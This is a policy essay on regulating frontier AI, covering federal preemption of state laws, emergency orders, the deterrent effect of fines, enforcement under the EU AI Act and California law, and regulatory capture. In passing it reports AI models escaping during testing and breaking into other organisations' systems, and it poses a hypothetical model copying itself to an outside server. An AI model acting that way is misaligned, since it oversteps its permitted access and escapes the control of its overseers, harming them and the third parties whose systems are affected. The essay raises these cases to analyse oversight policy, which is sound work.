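A government may also have a legal power but no office to use it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes its main regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of the definitions. That official would have 180 days to write rules on developers' frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and which changes to a model count as substantial.

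### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not impose new duties on developers in these areas. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this restriction. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children. Their attorneys general could request the federal incident reports and sue developers under the act.

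An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have displaced for three years every state law that specifically regulates AI model development. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned the current floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower version won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the revision dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections but kept a confidential channel for reporting incidents, so an employee could use the channel and still lose their job.

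The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want federal safety standards to be a minimum that states can exceed. So does a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September, in a letter published by Carson's group, ARI (2026). The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, but the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

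Developers have a reasonable case for one set of rules. Complying with three states' separate incident forms and deadlines adds cost without obviously adding safety, and a federal agency can hire specialists that most states can't. But if the federal agency does nothing, a federal ceiling on state rules prevents states from acting as a backup. California is already preparing to go further. On 18 November it published recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists California among the governments considering an emergency shutdown power. The FRONTIER Act does not list shutdown orders among the subjects closed to states, so California could perhaps keep such a power, but it would depend on federal reports for much of the evidence needed to use it.

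### Proving that a catastrophe is imminent

In the earlier example, a model copied itself to a server outside the company. Suppose an engineer has told the Commerce Department about it, the developer blames a badly configured server, and officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the model is escaping control. They can't say whom it would harm, how, or when.

Under current law, governments can ask the developer to stop or try another export-control letter. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have to go to a judge, and the developer's lawyers would ask why a harm with no date and no identified victims counts as imminent. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) argues that details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" matter more than the headline thresholds.

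The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent" but defines it loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm above thresholds much like those in Anthropic's draft. Read literally, the risk has to be present, but the deaths may be months away. Officials would still have to connect the escaped copy to a possible disaster on that scale, but they would not have to show that one was about to happen.

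The bill's procedure also favours acting early. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. If time was too short, the Secretary could do so without warning the developer. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. No court could review the order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. A judge could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not simply because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

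A rough calculation shows why the standard of proof matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that wrongly stopping a harmless model costs $2 billion and failing to stop a dangerous one costs $100 billion. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, stopping it has the lower expected cost when 100*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.02. At a probability of 30 percent, the expected cost is $30 billion for waiting and $1.4 billion for stopping the model. Yet a court that required proof that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would refuse to order the stop at that probability.

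The same arithmetic also supports a demanding standard. A government that stopped every model with a 2 percent chance of being dangerous would be wrong 49 times out of 50. Each mistake would hurt customers as well as the developer, as in June, when a restriction aimed at foreigners cut off every user. Officials may also overestimate the danger, especially after a frightening incident. And if suspicion were enough to justify an order, an administration could punish a company it disliked and call it safety. A judge has no stake in the dispute, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could pick the hearing officer who reviews the Secretary's own order. Due process can also make an order last, since a company is less likely to overturn one based on evidence that has already been tested.

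The main argument against requiring proof in court is that officials would have to rely largely on evidence the developer had selected. The developer might also publish the model's weights before the court ruled. And a regulator that expects to lose may never ask for an order, so the power could go unused even if no judge had ever refused one.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible if the court route would replace existing powers, since Commerce needed no judge's approval in June. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, because its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter that gave a different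 reason might still be valid, but the developer could argue in court that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the company's draft bill put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some measures Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agreed that a draft need not contain everything its author wants, but argued that circulating one still signals which compromises the author would accept.

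American safety law already lets some regulators stop dangerous work immediately, while others need a court order. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. A workplace safety inspector who finds one in a factory can warn the workers and the employer, but if the employer refuses to act, the Labor Department has to ask a court for an order. The mine rule allows faster action but also more false alarms. For AI, the choice between the two rules depends mainly on whether a mistaken halt would be easier to undo than a mistaken release. It usually would be, if the halt is short and the government has to justify extending it.

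## Penalties measured against the size of the firms

An order or a safety rule changes a developer's conduct only if the developer expects disobedience to cost more than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker worked out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats a potential offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, weighted by the chance of receiving it. In its simplest form, a fine *F* that arrives with probability *p* deters a breach worth *G* to the company only if

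*pF* ≥ *G*

If a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being punished, the fine must be at least $50 million to deter the company by itself. Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of that chance, so a regulator that enforces strictly but quietly deters less than it could. This calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. Companies obey many laws because their staff would object to breaking them or because customers would leave.

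### What the fines come to

Of the AI laws described so far, Europe's allows the largest fines, up to 3 percent of a firm's worldwide turnover. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

Most of the American bills would also set penalties in fixed sums. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Penalties under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would start at $1 million a day, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. Another Warner bill would charge at least $100,000 a day for selling a frontier model without first giving it to the National Security Agency, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A bipartisan bill that relies on independent verifiers would set the penalty at $1 million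 per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The last column of the table applies these sums to an invented developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Law or bill | Status | Penalty | For a company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Up to 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue |
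| SB 53 (California) | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | About ten minutes of revenue |
| Independent-verifier bill | Proposed | $1 million per violation | About ten minutes of revenue |
| Schatz–Warner | Proposed | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million for a year, or 0.18% of revenue |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Proposed | At least $1 million a day | At least $365 million for a year, or 0.73% |
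| Warner's NSA bill | Proposed | At least $100,000 a day | At least $36.5 million for a year, or 0.07% |

Some of these totals could be higher. A prosecutor may find several violations in one episode, and the last two bills set minimum penalties, so a court could go well above them.

Suppose a rule requires a month of safety testing before release, and the new model would raise the company's revenue by a tenth. Monthly revenue is about $4.17 billion, so skipping the test brings in an extra $417 million. A fine of $1.5 billion deters this only if *p* is at least 417/1,500, or about 28 percent. A daily penalty is a much weaker deterrent because it runs only while the breach lasts. If the company releases the model a month early and then complies, 30 days at $1 million cost it $30 million, so it would gain even if it were certain to pay. The daily rate would have to be nearly $14 million to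 cancel the gain.

To impose the maximum fine, the regulator must discover the breach, prove it, decide that it warrants the maximum, and defend the decision in court. If each step has an independent probability of 70 percent, the chance of all four is 24 percent, which is below the required 28 percent. *Article 101*, the AI Act's penalty clause, lets the European Commission fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and requires it to consider their gravity and duration and any commitments the company has made. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the company expects to pay half the maximum, the required probability doubles to 56 percent.

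The European cap also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind the current revenue of companies that grow as fast as AI developers do. If the company's revenue had tripled to $50 billion, a prompt fine could not exceed about $500 million, and punishment would have to be 83 percent likely to serve as a deterrent. A slower case might allow a larger fine, but a later payment deters less. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $1.5 billion due in seven years is worth about $770 million today, so punishment would have to be 54 percent likely.

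The $417 million figure is uncertain. A delayed product may still make some of its sales later, so the true gain could be smaller. It could also be much larger if customers who switch to a rival during that month never come back.

### Disasters larger than the company

Under Becker's condition, a larger fine can make up for weak enforcement, but only if the company can pay it. Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, so once a disaster is large enough, further harm does not increase the threat. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

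Suppose leaving out a safeguard adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the developer is worth $200 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $2 billion. A $5 billion safeguard would therefore be worth its cost to society but not to the shareholders. Making the company liable for the full damage doesn't change this, because it can't pay more than it is worth.

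A government can partly avoid this by punishing the missing safeguard before any disaster happens. The fine then needs to exceed only the cost of the safeguard divided by the chance of punishment. In this example, that would be $10 billion if the chance of punishment were 50%. The company could probably raise that much, but it is a fifth of annual revenue and nearly seven times the European maximum. Fines at the current level are therefore much better at enforcing cheap precautions, such as publishing a report or running a short test, than expensive ones.

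Small fines may make conduct worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt an obligation to the staff, but came to see late pickup as a service they could buy.

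A developer could come to treat a $1 million penalty the same way, as the cost of releasing on time. But the parents paid a few dollars and faced no further consequences, while a company that knowingly breaks the law may face harsher treatment the next time and awkward questions from business customers. A developer is less likely to treat a fine as a price if it rises with each violation and comes with an order to stop.

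### The record under AI laws

In March 2026, before the EU AI Office could fine anyone, an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This fits Becker's account, though large companies also have more secrets to protect.

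The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Some reports give the date as 1 September, when the Commission discussed the requests in public. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes letters to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their safety practices, such as how they prevent theft of a model. The safety questions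 therefore probably went to far fewer companies than the headlines suggested.

If a company ignores such a request, the European Commission can send another and can fine the company only if it fails to answer the second, according to Euractiv. This gradual approach is deliberate, since the Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

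In October the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

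Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). So four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not formally accused either company. This pace is quick by the standards of European enforcement, but a frontier developer can release several models in that time.

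The Commission may also lose, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts doubted in October that the Act extended that far. This doubt lowers *p* in Becker's condition for every developer that tests a dangerous model internally, whatever the size of the fine.

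California has moved faster in court, though mainly with older laws. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in a formal investigation of the same summer's incident. In mid-November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the accusations of public nuisance and deceptive claims about safety, which a state could have brought before it had any AI law.

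Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack. The legislature had passed the law after trading away provisions on liability, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The law does cover broken promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that in September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, by not publishing them for its latest models. California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 by early December. Even if it proved this breach, the maximum penalty would equal ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

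### What large technology fines changed

Older competition and data-protection cases show how such fines work when a regulator imposes them. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Google in November 2010 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and fined it €2.42 billion in June 2017. That was about 3 percent of the parent company's turnover the year before, the same share as the AI Act's maximum. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. Google changed its search page in 2017 to let rival shopping services bid for places in the shopping box, but in March 2025 the Commission provisionally found, under a newer law, that Google Search was still favouring Google's own services.

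In May 2023, Ireland's data-protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, a decision that took less than three years. It also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers within about five months. Before the deadline, the EU and the United States agreed on new rules that made such transfers lawful again, so Meta never had to stop. Meta appealed against the fine, and the Irish regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it.

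The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy order. The case took 16 months. Facebook's share price rose the day news of the settlement came out, presumably because investors had feared worse. The settlement also created a privacy committee on the company's board and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. In 2023 the commission accused the company of breaking the new order.

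These three cases show that billions of dollars may be too little to settle a matter central to a company's business, and that the orders attached to a fine can matter more than the money. They leave open how many other companies obeyed the law because they saw what happened to Google and Meta.

### Sanctions other than fines, and whether companies believe them

Keeping a product off the market can work much faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. Service resumed four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy information, an age check and a form for people who did not want it to train on their data. These changes were easy to make, though, and a developer might resist longer if the regulator demanded months of safety work.

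Court orders have a similar advantage, because a company that disobeys a judge risks contempt proceedings and mounting penalties. But a judge needs someone to check compliance, and checking is difficult when the order concerns training inside a data centre.

Personal liability avoids the problem of limited liability, since a company cannot serve a prison sentence for its chief executive. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, makes some senior managers criminally liable if their company withholds information from the regulator. Personal liability works better for a duty to report incidents, where prosecutors can identify who had to sign the report, than for a failed safety judgement, to which dozens of people may have contributed. Fear of prosecution could also discourage those people from writing down their doubts.

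A government can also stop buying from a company. The US Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and lifted the ban 16 months later when BP agreed to new safety and ethics rules. The threat of a ban matters little to a developer that sells mostly to private customers. A ban is also awkward to carry out if the government's own agencies rely on the developer's model.

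A company may reasonably expect the government to back down from a drastic sanction that would hurt many bystanders. In 2002 US prosecutors indicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The firm collapsed, tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court later overturned its conviction. In 2013 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to bring charges against them, because prosecuting them could damage the economy.

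Under Becker's condition, a harsher threat can deter less if it is less likely to be carried out. Suppose withdrawal from Europe would cost the invented developer $10 billion, and the developer puts the chance of it at 1 percent. The expected cost is $100 million, well below the $417 million it gains by skipping the test. A $1.5 billion fine with a 30 percent chance has an expected cost of $450 million and would deter the developer. The threat of withdrawal would also deter it if the chance were just over 4 percent, but the chance of withdrawal may fall as more hospitals, banks and offices build their work around the model.

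The European Commission has tried to keep its threat of enforcement credible. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June gives developers some reason to take this warning seriously, though the letter's effect lasted only weeks.

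Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way round the problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence, so the next step is always severe enough to matter but mild enough that firms believe the regulator will take it. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes calls for a similar approach, in which the Commission would start with requests for information, then move to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. As a step between a fine and a recall, the Commission could restrict only a developer's newest model until the missing tests were complete. Customers would keep the version they already used, but the developer would lose the head start it gained by skipping the tests.

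## Independence from industry and from politicians

A large fine deters a developer only if a regulator is independent enough of industry and elected leaders to seek it. A regulator is independent of industry if it can reach findings that cost companies money without losing the information, goodwill or future jobs those companies provide. It is independent of elected leaders if they can't dismiss its head, cut its budget or suppress its reports because they dislike its findings.

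Protecting a regulator from politicians can leave it closer to industry, because its officials still hear from the regulated companies every week even if they seldom hear from a president or a legislator. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge, was an independent commission whose members the president could not dismiss at will. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none. Senate hearings in 1975 drew attention to what this arrangement cost passengers, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that phased out the board's control over routes and fares.

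### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase “regulatory capture”. ProMarket (2021) traces part of Stigler's reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who had shown that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

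Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $200 million and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. Its benefits would total $3 billion and its costs $1 billion. But each developer has $200 million at stake and can pay a team of lawyers to fight the rule, while hardly anyone will spend an evening reading a draft regulation for a $10 benefit. Five companies can also agree fairly easily on how to share the cost of a campaign.

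The companies also have an advantage in information. Policymakers who know they don't understand a technology turn to those who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that for AI these are mostly the dominant companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. An official may then write a weak rule in good faith because every engineer consulted said a stronger one was impractical.

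Staff also move between agencies and companies. Agencies such as the UK's AI Security Institute need to recruit from AI developers, but a tester who hopes to return to a developer at several times the salary has a reason not to antagonize it. Officials and executives who attend the same conferences and use the same vocabulary can come to share an outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. The officials may not notice this happening.

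Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong, as another essay in ProMarket argues, because governments have often imposed rules that industries fought hard against. Groups outside the regulated industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies among the groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, and any of them might try to turn an AI regulator against a useful product.

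### Proving capture

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to get the new Interstate Commerce Commission abolished. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Olney was predicting this, and his letter doesn't show that it happened.

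Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, specifically enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
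3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that a policy benefits an industry is not enough to prove regulatory capture, since nearly every policy benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard of proof, but they don't consider it fully proven that the airlines caused the policy.

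Suppose a developer asks an agency to drop a test that delays every release by a month, saying that a shorter test catches the same dangers. The agency agrees. Several of its staff used to work for the developer, its managers met the company's lobbyists in private, and the decision is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company. These facts suggest capture, so independent evaluators run both tests on the same 20 models. If the shorter test catches every danger that the longer one does, the policy hasn't moved away from the public interest, and the agency agreed with industry because industry was right. If the shorter test misses two dangerous models that the longer one catches, the second condition holds, and the private meetings become evidence for the third.

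An agency that can't test models itself has to rely on the developer's results, and its critics can't tell a sound decision from one shaped by industry influence. The ability to test models therefore protects an agency's independence as well as its competence. Reiss (2012) argues that scholars should stop name-calling and find out empirically when a close relationship between regulator and industry serves the public. An agency can help by publishing the reasons and data behind its decisions.

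Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard for proving capture may lead them to miss real cases. For AI that could be dangerous, because there may be no proof that a weakened rule mattered until a disaster happens. But a legislature can guard against capture on much weaker evidence, by limiting job moves between regulators and industry or requiring officials to disclose their meetings.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation does less good than it should but is still better than none. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. Evidence that developers influence an AI agency is therefore a reason to reform the agency, but rarely to close it.

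### How AI companies influence policy

Stigler worried about companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss describe corrosive capture, in which companies instead weaken the rules or their enforcement. Experts on AI policy worry more about the corrosive kind. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed specialists in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and most feared weak regulation or none at all. Companies using AI policy to hold back competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews.

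Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. They then counted the interviews in which experts called each of 15 channels important.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
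| Academic capture | Shape research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models, or select favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor articles and events, or cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund politicians or offer them favours | 4 |

Companies can shape the policy agenda without asking for a particular vote. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or publishing safety policies that then became the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O as an example of the revolving door between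 government and industry. He is a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have covered the company.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The study also provides only limited evidence of how much influence companies have. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts show how often experts considered a channel important, not how often it changed a policy. In early 2024, the United States, Britain and the European Union were also not yet enforcing any rules on such models.

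For a newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, most commonly claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. Few of these cases would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, since a company can argue against a rule, or even break one, without changing what the regulator does. But both studies found that companies tried hard to influence how officials and the public think about regulation, which suggests that lobbying records miss much of the effort.

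Industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and the total number of these lobbyists rose by 120 percent that year, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023.

### Campaign money in 2026

Donations came up as an important channel of influence in only four of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024. The sums spent on elections have since become much larger, so the study is already out of date on this point. AI super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

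Two rival networks spent the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections.

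The networks did most of their spending early. They put $50.7 million into the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, and well over a third of that went to one contest in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million there opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side's money clearly changed the district's position on AI.

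In November, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. In the closest races, most of the Republicans the two networks supported also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

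These results are good evidence that the money could not reliably determine who won, but they are weaker evidence about whether it influenced the winners. Republicans who lost may have lost because of their party, and Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Money spent on a safe seat hardly affects who wins it, but it may earn the goodwill of someone who will soon vote on AI bills. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may also hesitate to sponsor a law like his, and election results would not show either effect.

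Stigler would have suspected Anthropic of funding campaigns for stricter rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a company that lobbies for a rule that serves the public has not captured the regulator, whatever its motives. But campaigners who depend on one developer's money may hesitate to criticise that developer, and a regulator needs critics who are free to attack any company.

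In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers company influence a reversible obstacle to restraining AI, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, company influence does the most harm by delaying government action until something irreversible has happened.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

American law bars an airliner design from carrying passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, a power that most AI agencies lack. But the FAA has never employed enough specialists to check every part, so it has long delegated some of the work to manufacturers' engineers. From 2009, Boeing itself chose the engineers who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. It also paid them and managed their careers. The company's unit grew to about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw it.

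The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in 2020, found that four of the engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew of this result and that none reported it to the agency.

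In 2016 Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training specialists to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. They agreed because they believed it activated only in rare high-speed conditions. Boeing had a strong interest in keeping training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

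The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer another 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. A jury later acquitted a former Boeing chief technical pilot accused of deceiving the agency about MCAS.

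The training specialists made a bad decision because they lacked the facts, and an agency with no industry sympathies could have made the same one. There is stronger evidence of capture in the House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over how well the MAX's rudder cables needed protecting. Boeing also lobbied for a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. Congress passed it weeks before the first crash, too late to affect the MAX's certification, but in doing so elected politicians moved the regulator closer to industry. In 2020, after the crashes, Congress strengthened the FAA's oversight again by requiring it to approve the people whom manufacturers choose to do delegated work.

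The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be more independent of developers than Boeing's engineers were of Boeing, because they would work for separate, licensed organisations. But developers would still choose and hire them, and a verifier known for awkward findings might struggle to find clients. The FAA's experience suggests that the government should at least approve the choice of verifier, and that verifiers should report directly to an agency with enough experts of its own to question them.

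### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI, the American testing unit, has recently had trouble with its independence from politicians. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments of what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISSI was still not publishing its research in November, when two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, ABC News reported, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

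The administration has kept other parts of its testing policy private as well. In August it finished the voluntary framework under which developers submit models for testing but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the records. It then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

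Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the unit's findings to please the technology industry, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. Publishing a finding that a model is good at hacking could help attackers, so security is a plausible reason for some of the secrecy. It is a weaker reason for publishing nothing, since an agency can describe a danger without giving instructions, and the British institute published its results on Anthropic's Mythos. Without any reports, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened the unit's conclusions.

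The halt does not meet the test for capture on present evidence either. Politicians can silence a regulator for their own reasons, and nobody has shown that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI had wanted the unit strengthened.

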